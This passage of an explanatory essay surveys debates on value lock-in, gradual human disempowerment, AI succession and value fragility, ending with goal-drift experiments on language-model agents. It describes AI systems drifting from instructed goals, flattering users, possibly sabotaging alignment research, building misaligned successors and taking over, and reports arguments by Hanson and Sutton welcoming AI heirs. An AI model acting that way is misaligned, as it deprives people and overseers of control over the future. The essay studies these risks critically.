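Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values greatly, and that software decays even though it never dies. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on immortality alone. It has less force against the argument that an AI could be reset to an earlier state, because no firm can consult its founder as he was on the first day. Software decays largely because the systems around it change, and a dominant institution could prevent those changes, though this would lead to stagnation.

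Hanson also thinks that lasting world domination would require one AI system to get far ahead of all others, which he considers unlikely. But the main claim made by Finnveden and his co-authors assumes instead that most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution. Hanson's point that alien civilisations would end any "forever" in roughly a billion years limits the more extravagant claims, but it makes little difference to people facing a million years of bad government.

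Goals that shift as AI systems learn are a harder problem. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes resets and supervision, but concedes that it can't identify and rule out every source of drift. An institution that refused to hear any troubling argument might preserve its values but lose the ability to cope with anything new.

Distance would make this harder. A settlement 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer from Earth, so it couldn't refer hard cases to a central judge. It would have to carry its own copy of the founding mind, and the copies would learn about different worlds. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that the settlements could all use the same safeguards and agree in advance on a procedure for resolving differences. An institution that only wanted to survive could also stay within a few nearby star systems.

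Finnveden and his co-authors accept that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they couldn't later change themselves. But if there is a fixed 0.1% chance each year that some society does so, the chance that it happens at least once is 63% over 1,000 years and 95% over 3,000. An open society could close itself off in any of those years and might never reopen. The long-run chance would be lower if societies learned to guard against the danger and the yearly chance fell.

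### Keeping later change possible

In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against aiming for any particular utopia, since people don't yet know what the best future looks like. He prefers what he calls *viatopia*, a state from which society can steer itself towards something good. His model is the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which set out how decisions would be made and left many of them to later generations.

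But someone would have to protect that process. MacAskill himself writes of a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks the real danger is that a central power strong enough to limit competition and protect centuries of reflection would also be strong enough to lock in its own values. Dividing that power among several democracies, as MacAskill favours, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

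AI developers could also build systems that accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify a goal so that an AI system pursuing it lets people update the goal at any time, so a training mistake need not be permanent. The system might still do great damage before anyone asked for an update. People also still choose the system's goals, and even a perfectly correctable system will follow their wishes if those wishes have drifted.

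Forethought proposes delaying the settlement of space, or making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. The restrictions could take effect only when they became relevant, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may find such a rule easier to accept while settlement still seems remote.

When a decision can't wait, MacAskill recommends making it explicitly temporary, so that it lapses unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements opened after five years, and those agreements took effect four years after that. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States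 to join. MacAskill thinks this approach is especially suitable for the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space, where nobody yet knows enough to decide well.

A fixed number of years may be too long when AI changes quickly. At the present pace, 20 years would cover between 20 and 80 AI generations, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. People must also be able to refuse renewal. If the city's charter lapsed every 20 years but nobody could draft a budget without the adviser, the council would renew it every time. The city would have to keep paying for part of its old finance office for as long as it wanted to be able to refuse.

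## The view that aligned AI would keep the future on course

Before renewing its charter, the invented city's council could ask its adviser what will happen to the flood walls over the next fifty years. An aligned adviser should answer honestly and suggest a remedy. Some researchers think that asking for such advice would prevent most versions of the slow scenario. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the convincing versions either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. He guessed that those outcomes were ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite aligned AI. He spent a couple of days on the notes and called them very rough.

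Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took a similar position in the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He doubts their conclusion holds if developers can, at little extra cost, align each AI system with the people it acts for.

### Advice, ownership and votes

Greenblatt expects people to ask AI systems where different ways of running a company or government would lead, and to reject any that the systems predict would end with everyone losing control. Self-interest would be enough to motivate this, because shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power. Greenblatt doubts that many of them would set an AI system to pursue an organisation's mission without keeping the right to overrule it.

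Davidson makes a similar case about money, arguing that people would own the wealth, though very unequally. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, developers can keep adding copies until pay barely covers the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they still earn more than that, governments could tax away over half of it. Davidson also suggests giving everyone a sum to invest and letting them spend only the returns, so that nobody's income depends on a political decision each year.

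Duvenaud replied under Davidson's post that some AI-run businesses will earn more than their running costs and reinvest the surplus, as successful companies do now. He also pointed out that people who lose their savings today can still work, whereas people who live entirely on investments have no other source of income, so a single theft or bad law would do them more damage.

Greenblatt's argument also relies on Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*, that an aligned AI system could do for its owner whatever an unaligned one could do to gain influence. People should therefore keep, on average, roughly the share of influence they start with. Suppose unaligned AI systems hold 1% of the world's resources and people hold the rest. If the AI systems put all their resources into gaining future influence and people put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems end up with about 9% of that influence.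 Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that leaves people with most of the influence. Another participant in the discussion applied the same reasoning to people who ignore good advice, arguing that if only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold but wouldn't disappear.

The assumption is weaker if people have needs that AI systems don't. In another version of Duvenaud's comparison of humanity to monkeys beside a growing city, the monkeys have loyal human advocates. The advocates can see what is happening, but they can't always create wealth as well as people who don't represent anyone. The monkeys eventually have to sell their land, and then they go bankrupt paying rent.

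Greenblatt thinks aligned AI could meet people's basic needs very cheaply. By his estimate, feeding everyone costs about 1% of world GDP today, and that share would shrink as AI grew the economy. Another participant objected that living as comfortably as people do now costs closer to 100% of today's GDP. But in an economy a hundred times larger, that would take only 1%. The greatest strain would therefore come early, when AI already competes with people for land and energy but hasn't yet made the world much richer.

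### Time to notice

People may recognise a takeover only when it is too late to stop it, but a slow loss of influence would give them time to study the problem and use better AI to deal with it. Davidson therefore suggests leaving much of the work for later.

Like Shulman, Davidson doubts that mild misalignment would last, because fairly well aligned AI could help build better aligned AI. He adds that people could set millions of AI systems to work researching the problem, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. If these systems were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be a takeover. Davidson allows for a third case, in which the systems neither sabotage the research nor care whether it succeeds, but he thinks people would probably notice. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* includes a similar hopeful story, in which people build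 an aligned replacement for themselves, which then solves the remaining alignment problems.

This is a strong argument that accidental misalignment would not last for centuries if somebody wants to fix it. Davidson concedes that AI advisers are more likely to warn people about starvation than about a future that is merely much worse than it could have been. The city's lack of an archive doesn't cause hunger, so an adviser can be helpful for decades without mentioning it if the council never asks.

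Waiting is also risky if some choices can't be undone. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that asking aligned AI to solve the problem could work, but he worries that people may take irreversible steps first, such as making very powerful AI systems available to everyone. He would therefore start work on the problem now and keep the AI's help as a fallback.

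### The case for handing decisions over

People may be better off even if they lose the habit of making decisions. Davidson describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do better on every count. If an AI system gets people more of what they want than they could get for themselves, handing over a decision increases their control over the result. Refusing could then be a "grave mistake", and he compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. By this standard, the city benefited from its first adviser.

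People may also have little choice about whether to hand over to AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that avoiding deference becomes less competitive and less feasible as AI improves. Deferring here means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building aligned successors, handling outside risks and making strategic decisions. The paper recommends deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed, which leaves people to decide when to hand over and to which system.

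Handing over a decision can improve results while making the decision harder to take back. The city's budgets improved, but it no longer had staff who could write one. The handover is worthwhile if the adviser and its successors stay aligned, or if the council pays to keep the ability to reverse it. Davidson's view is also conditional, since he objects only to keeping people in their jobs after there is strong evidence of deep alignment.

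### Who can act on the advice

When Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask AI for advice and change course, Kulveit asked who "we" were. He imagined a user who learns from an honest AI assistant that people are losing their influence and that the government needs massive reform, but who can do nothing about it. The assistant explains that government-aligned systems are watching it, so it can't advise on destabilising the government, and offers some mental health tips instead.

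Kulveit thinks even powerful people might have little control, because presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution too. If a government's AI systems serve the state as a whole, its leaders may end up approving decisions they have no real power to change. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is on its way to dictatorship. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee their loss of power and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI system loyal to a state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

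Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example of power that survives only in name. The tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. A commenter replied that it took a good deal of bloodshed for the monarchy to lose its power. Charles I was beheaded, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later kings gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. The monarchy therefore shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not that rulers give up power without noticing.

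Some people will have good advice and the power to act on it but still make bad decisions. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, calls this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI system that satisfies unwise preferences won't create wisdom from nothing. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and Byrnes sees no reason access to AI would have changed the result. Officials may also ask AI how to avoid blame rather than whether a rule makes sense.

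Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view, and it relies on the same weakness. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell it. The companies stop offering more truthful systems because those systems make them look bad, and they come to believe their own marketing. The few people who still want the truth control less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote on how to use the rest. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, which may make it truthful elsewhere, and companies have good reasons to use truthful systems internally.

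Greenblatt answers that in all these cases some powerful people will listen, even if many others are deluded. That makes it less likely that all humans lose power, but it does much less to protect people who had little power to begin with.

### A successor with a 90% chance of being aligned

Competition could make people ignore a warning they fully understand. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher and one of Kulveit's co-authors, imagines two rival groups with AI systems. One tells its AI to become as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its members must stay in charge. Krueger expects the first group to win and its members to lose control. Greenblatt replied that an aligned AI could compete just as hard and still let its owners decide how to use what it gains. He also asked why only one group would survive.

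In Krueger's best example, an AI system that neither disobeys nor hides anything offers to build its owner a successor that will beat the competition. It tells the owner that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and Krueger expects people to accept. His example stops at a single offer, but competition could lead to many. If people accepted ten and the outcomes were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would fall below one half at the seventh and to about 35% (0.9^10) at the tenth. At the present pace, ten successions would take between two and a half and ten years.

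Suppose two firms share a market equally and each receives this offer. A successor takes the whole market from a rival firm without one, but if the successor is misaligned, its owners get nothing. The table shows the market share that a firm's owners can expect to control.

| | If the rival refuses | If the rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The firm refuses | 50% | 0% |
| The firm accepts | 90% | 45% |

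Each firm does better by accepting, whatever the other does. But if both accept, each expects 45% instead of the 50% it would have kept had both refused. After ten rounds, each can expect to control about 17%. Both owners are worse off, even though each AI system has given honest advice and followed its owner's instructions.

An owner might refuse for several reasons:

- **The harm from a failure.** An owner who thought a misaligned successor five times as bad as winning the whole market is good would refuse whatever the rival did. But some owners care mainly about their own lifetimes. Krueger imagines people settling for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI can do as it pleases.
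- **An agreement with the rival.** Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy, since only a few companies and states matter, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI can help them negotiate. In arguing against himself, he also noted a difficulty. To check that another country's AI will keep a promise, an AI system may need to inspect its code and training data, and that country may fear for its secrets.
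- **The chance to wait.** If another month of testing would raise the odds from 90% to 99%, ten successions would have about a 90% chance of going well. The owner then has to decide whether a month's delay is affordable.

Greenblatt worked through a version of that last choice. A careful company is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. If alignment requires no delay, the company has a 50% chance of winning. If it must stop for a month to do safety work, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, so its chance falls to one in three. If the safety work has a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance that the company both wins and aligns its AI is one in six. Greenblatt considers this a serious loss but expects it to happen only once, because AI systems that care about alignment would help align their successors.

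Krueger expects every new system to need careful checking, because nobody should trust it unchecked even if it is perfectly aligned. He also expects this checking to keep taking a lot of resources. If the careful side loses 10% once, it keeps 90% of what it would have had, but if it loses 10% at each of ten successions, it keeps only 35%.

Much therefore depends on whether later systems can repair an earlier mistake, or reduce the risk of the next one.

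| What happens over ten successions | Chance that the tenth system is aligned |
|---|---|
| A 10% risk each time, with no repairs | 35% |
| The same, but people repair half the failures before the next succession | 60% |
| The same, but they repair nine failures in ten | 90% |
| The risk halves each time, starting from 10% | 81% |
| One unknown fact, with a 90% chance of being favourable, decides all ten outcomes | 90% |

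Repair is plausible if the owner keeps the previous system, the new one doesn't resist, and somebody is still looking for faults. It is much less so if the new system seeks power, or if going back means losing to a rival that has moved to a newer system. A falling risk would help even without repairs, and Davidson and Greenblatt expect AI systems that work on alignment to bring the risk down. The 35% figure shows how a series of tempting offers can end badly, but treating it as a forecast means assuming that nobody learns anything from one succession to the next.

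### Disagreements about words and about cooperation

Some of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit means an AI system that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between the developer's wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks people could still lose their influence even if every system met that standard. He agrees that they wouldn't if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after learning more and thinking for longer. If the council only ever asked for satisfied residents, the city's adviser is aligned in the first sense but may not be in the second.

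People may have conflicting wishes, such as keeping a comfortable belief and avoiding the harm it will do them. Byrnes points out that an AI could follow the first wish faithfully and leave them miserable, so a bad result doesn't prove that the AI was misaligned. Kulveit fears that a system that tries to work out what such people would want on reflection could reach almost any conclusion. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen complains that people use "gradual disempowerment" for several different scenarios, some of which make no sense, and that these scenarios have largely unrelated solutions.

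Agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the argument. Davidson told Kulveit that even under the weaker definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power. His main doubt was about systems that handled conflicts badly and hid it.

The two sides also disagree about how well people with good advisers would cooperate. Duvenaud asks whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a truce, or they might compete to make threats that can't be withdrawn, or advise the weaker states to reject any deal that could leave them powerless later. Krueger adds that even when everyone would gain from cooperating, there is often no obviously right way to divide the gains. Aligning each system better with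 its own user wouldn't resolve these conflicts, because the users want different things.

### If a few people keep control

Davidson and Greenblatt both take seriously the danger that a few people will hold nearly all the power. This could happen without a planned coup if leaders leave markets and competition alone while most people lose their jobs and bargaining power but the owners of AI do not. *Extreme power concentration* warns that states that no longer need their people could become more stable and more totalitarian than any before them.

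Some people still consider this less bad than losing control to AI. In their view, the worst catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and that potential survives as long as some human decides what AI does. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* wrote that if a billionaire seized the Earth and killed almost everyone except ideological allies, this would be a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself". A human ruler might share some values with everyone else and might later have a change of heart. But the technology that lets an institution keep one goal for millions of years would also let a ruler do so.

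This ranking makes sense only to someone who cares mainly about whether human values shape the distant future. Someone who cares about how many people survive or live freely has much less reason to prefer a human tyrant to an indifferent AI. Greenblatt doesn't think the typical person should find his argument reassuring.

Reducing one of the two dangers also tends to increase the other. When fewer people hold power, they can more easily keep AI under human control, but everyone else has less say in what they do with it. A dozen leaders can agree to turn down a risky successor AI more easily than a million competing firms can, and a single ruler with no rivals could take as long as necessary to test one.

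## The view that a future shaped by AI values need not be a loss

Anyone who says the future has gone off course assumes there was a course it should have followed. Most accounts of drift measure it against what people want today. Some writers reject that standard and expect the distant future to have unfamiliar values whoever runs it. A few would be proud to see AI systems run it.

### Three ways to judge one city

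Suppose the invented city gives the vote to its digital residents, AI systems with lives and interests of their own. They multiply quickly and soon outnumber everyone else, a possibility that MacAskill (2025) raises in *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse. They run the city competently and mostly for their own benefit. The human residents live well but lose every vote. The digital residents spend their time working, learning and making friends, though they feel very little pleasure.

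Most people today would not want to hand their city over to software, so by *present human values* the city has gone badly off course. If people who spent years getting to know the digital residents would conclude that denying them the vote had been unjust, then the city is doing well by the *values people would reach on reflection*. And if pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good, whatever anyone thinks, then by the standard of *objective good* the city is wasting resources that could have supported far happier beings.

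Present values are the easiest to check, but they may include mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that even the victims of past injustices such as slavery often didn't see them as wrong. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AI should be aligned with human preferences, since some humans are sadists. Reflection could correct such mistakes, but different people might reach different answers.

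If there are objective moral facts, they would determine whether a future shaped by AI values is a loss. But Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) warn in *Convergence and Compromise* that the correct moral view might be too alien to motivate anyone. People who don't believe in objective moral facts can instead judge such a future by the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

### Descendants who would differ anyway

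Robin Hanson, the economist who sees fear of AI as part of a wider fear of changing values, accepts that AI values will depart from present human ones. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that the future "was never going to be aligned" even without AI. He starts from three claims:

- Human cultures can take very different forms.
- Over the last 100,000 years, they have changed at a rate that roughly tracks technological and economic change.
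- Technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are right, people alive today may have to share the world with more powerful descendants who have very different values. Hanson adds in *AI is Acceleration* that descendants have won most conflicts with their ancestors, who made great sacrifices for them anyway. To prevent this, one generation would need unprecedented power over those that follow.

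The forecast of a fiftyfold speed-up is the weakest of the three claims. If change stayed near its present pace without AI, people alive today would see much smaller changes, and AI would be to blame for any beyond those. The argument also shows only that departure from present values is normal, so someone who would be horrified by both a human future and an AI one can accept every step of it.

Many of Hanson's readers told him they worry less about human descendants than about AI because humans would still share more of their values. He replied that they couldn't say much about why. Having similar bodies does limit how far human values drift, but it is hard to say by how much over thousands of years.

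### AI systems as heirs

Hanson also thinks people should regard AI systems as their children. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants. He argues that for at least ten thousand years most of this has been culture, not DNA. In his view, developers are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as love, laughter, friendship and respect for law, which the systems will tend to pass on to their successors. He compares stopping this to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people living in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed.

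Hanson insists that he means the word "descendant" literally, and *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines it as anything similar that a thing causes to exist later. Even a pebble kicked into another pebble has a descendant of a sort. He thinks the descendants most worth supporting are those that inherit many features, need help, do little harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely, and that advanced AI will do well on these criteria.

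A reader objected that widening the meaning of "descendant" doesn't make people care about everything the word then covers, and that Hanson hadn't explained why they should. This is the main gap in his argument. Hanson appeals to natural selection, which he says favours creatures that support their descendants, but natural selection also favours having as many children as possible, and few people feel obliged to do that. His test also counts against some AI heirs. A system that pushed human children aside would be harming other descendants, and one whose concern for people faded over many successions would have inherited less than it first seemed to.

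Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. He reasons that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He sees this as a great transition in the history of the universe, from beings that copy themselves without understanding how they work to beings that understand and design their successors. In his view, people can choose to regard AI systems as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

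Patel accepted all four steps, but they didn't reassure him. He said the Nazis were human too, and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He would also have wanted to know what a revolution in Russia in the early 1900s would change before supporting it. Sutton, who thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", answered that most people have little influence over it anyway. He agreed that change should be voluntary. That condition would rule out a takeover but not the decline of the invented city, where the council chose every step.

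Other supporters of AI succession would accept only certain AIs as successors. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor". The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella coined the phrase for an AI so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. This is a much stronger requirement than being descended from people, and it again raises the question of whose standard the successor has to meet.

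### The comparison with human rule

AI systems that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. MacAskill points out, in the Forethought essay on path-dependence, that to call this bad in the long run someone has to judge that civilisation worse than the one people would have built. It isn't enough to think that any civilisation is better than none. (The judgement concerns only the long run, since killing people would be terrible for them whatever came afterwards.)

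He makes a similar point about extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he thinks there would be about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these replacements were as good on average as human civilisation, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less in the long run than it first appears.

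MacAskill suspects that most readers will think an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He doesn't dispute this, but he argues that it is inconsistent to be confident about that comparison while claiming that nobody could compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. Human-run futures may also differ enormously in value, so an AI-run future could be better than some and worse than others.

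*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that when many people compare a human future with an AI one, they imagine a stereotype, the *paperclip maximizer*, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Losing control to a civilisation of conscious AI systems with friendships and projects would be very different. Even if the stereotype is wrong, an AI civilisation could still be a bad one. The comparison requires evidence about what AI systems would want and whether they would have experiences at all.

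### How a small difference could ruin the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the best-known case against relaxed views of AI values in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that a future whose values did not come down reliably and in detail from human ones would contain "almost nothing of worth". To show why, he imagined minds with nearly all human values but one missing:

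- A mind that never gets bored might find one excellent experience and repeat it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants the feeling of discovery or love, but doesn't care whether it has discovered or loved anything, might live inside its own illusions.
- A mind that doesn't value experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky had no objection to a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he argued that wanting such a galaxy is itself a human value. Boredom, for instance, is a product of human evolution. Most possible minds would explore only as much as was useful and then stick to the best option they had found, so there would be no reason to expect variety unless someone with power wanted it.

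In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead to importantly different places under extreme optimisation. For example, a slightly wrong definition of happiness would mostly agree with the right one about ordinary human lives, since people with good friends and good health score well on both. But an AI that used the wrong definition and could rearrange matter at will would search a vastly larger range of possibilities for whatever scored highest on it. If the two definitions no longer agreed across that larger range, the arrangement the AI chose might be no better for happiness than one chosen at random. Researchers call this problem *extremal Goodhart*.

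Carlsmith notes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that this argument isn't conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites an objection from the researcher Katja Grace. A human face without a nose no longer looks typical, so faces are "fragile" too, yet machine learning systems that generate faces rarely leave out the nose. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would lose a whole human value by accident, but it is less reassuring about a system that looks for the most extreme example of something instead of a typical one.

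The argument is also weaker early in a slow loss of control. While the city's adviser chooses among ordinary budgets, a slightly wrong goal produces slightly wrong budgets. The same small error would matter much more if AI systems later gained the power to redesign people or settle other stars.

### Whether value multiplies or adds

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) without assuming that a mistaken AI optimises anything. They define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and give it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction would be better.

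They then imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living at peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. Most people would gladly accept this, but a single mistake, which might go unnoticed by everyone living there, could still deprive it of most of its potential. Its people might stay in one solar system when they could fill a galaxy with flourishing lives. They might own digital beings who deserve rights, or fill the world with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but never grow or choose anything.

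One mistake can do this much damage if value is a product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The table compares their product with their average, which is an equally weighted sum. It also shows what happens if people repair the one bad factor.

| How the factors combine | Value with one factor at 0.03 | Value after raising it to 0.90 |
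|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Product | 0.021 | 0.64 |

Yudkowsky's examples work only if the value of a future is something like the product of its parts, rather than their sum. If variety, contact with reality and conscious experience each added to the total, a future without one of them would still have the value of the others. He claimed that there is more than one human value whose loss alone would ruin everything, but not that this is true of all of them, so some could add while others multiply.

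Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication partly by comparison with a single life. Someone who has good work, close friends and plenty of money but suffers from severe depression may have a life closer to average than to excellent. This comparison supports a heavy penalty for one serious flaw, but not a loss of 98%.

Multiplying the factors instead of averaging them also changes how good a fairly lucky future would be. In the simple model, five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If a future's value is their product, a future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, about 7% of the 0.48 reached by a future better than 99.9% of them. If value were their average, that share would be about 68%. The result also depends on the factors' range. If none could fall below 0.8, the product would average 0.59 instead of 0.03.

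The case for worrying about a slow drift could depend on whether a future's worth is the average of how well it does on each value or the product. If ten values each ended up 10% short, the average would fall by 10%, but the product would fall by 65%.

A good future can still be hard to reach if value adds up across space, so that twice as many flourishing worlds are twice as good. A civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To achieve most of that value, a civilisation would have to spread much further and use its resources in nearly the best way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than most others.

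Value might instead have a ceiling that a modest civilisation could get close to. In that case, a lot depends on whether the ceiling applies to the good alone or to the good minus the bad. Suppose a civilisation spread over 10²² stars puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use. If the ceiling applies to the good alone, the good can't make up for a whole star system's worth of bad, and the future may lose most of its value. If it applies to the good minus the bad, one bad star system hardly matters. But then adding one pleasant solar system to a universe where good and bad exactly cancel could turn it from worthless to nearly ideal, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe.

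*On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises *W* + *U*, where *U* is human values and *W* is something else. If *W* can vary by at most one unit, the AI will never give up more than one unit of *U* to get more *W*. If losing one unit of *U* matters little, a world run by this AI would still be good. This makes adding an alien value much less dangerous than leaving out a human one. The guarantee fails if *W* has no limit, and it requires somebody to have specified *U* correctly.

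A future can also fall far short of the best feasible one without being bleak. One comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren, since the present world without any of its suffering might be worth no more. People who care mainly about their own families and neighbours could reasonably be content with such a future.

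Someone who accepts MacAskill's scale has a different reason to care about slow failures. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and would then get a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, removing all the risk to survival would add 2 percentage points of expected value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72, so most of the loss would come from futures in which people are alive and may be comfortable.

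### The same test for human heirs

The argument that values are fragile applies to humans as well as AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily choose endless repetition of one perfect experience, or a life of bliss inside an illusion, which are two of the futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Two utilitarians can agree about almost everything today even though one wants as much happiness as possible and the other only wants to prevent suffering. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might empty it. Carlsmith extends the argument to the absurd conclusion that people can't trust even their later selves, because a book or a love affair might have slightly changed their values.

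This creates a problem for anyone who fears AI heirs but trusts human ones. If small differences in values ruin the future, most human heirs would ruin it too, but if such differences are tolerable, AI systems with roughly human values might also do well. One possible reply is that humans would agree closely enough after reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that AI values will be much further from human values than human values are from each other. Carlsmith does think a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, but how far AI values will differ depends on the systems people actually build.

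A narrow target can still be hit if someone aims at it. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of powered flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. This is grounds for hope about human heirs only if some of them want to find out what is good and have enough power to act on it. The same condition applies to AI heirs, and Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future.

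Carlsmith thinks the problem is partly about the balance of power. People with different values have always lived together, relying partly on laws, checks and balances, and the fact that nobody can reorganise the whole world alone. A commenter on his essay argued that if every powerful newcomer with different values made people worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which seems false. But newcomers today still need to trade with the people around them. Carlsmith warns that a balance of power among many AI systems would do little for humans who had nothing left to offer and no way to defend themselves.

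## Do errors build up or get corrected? Evidence from current AI systems

People who disagree about which values should shape the future can still agree on how to test whether AI systems keep the goals people give them. Researchers have begun to run such tests on single agents during long tasks and on chains of models that learn from one another's output. Most of the drift they have measured levels off or fades. But it grows in some set-ups, and the longest chain ran for only about twenty rounds of training.

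### Agents on long tasks

In a *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had standing instructions to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. If a model put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies when left alone but only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

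All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make money. Adding a blunt order to ignore everything else removed most of the drift.

In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of trading, or more than 90,000 tokens (units of text slightly shorter than a word). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Agents more often erred by keeping old holdings they should have sold than by buying the wrong new ones. The equivalent in the invented city would be an adviser that stops cutting the archive's budget but never restores what its predecessors cut.

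Agents drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so the length of the task didn't seem to be the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy patterns in their own past behavior, though most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant. If that explanation is right, one mistake can make the next more likely.

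Newer models did much better when they started the run themselves. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with models from 2025, and every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably.

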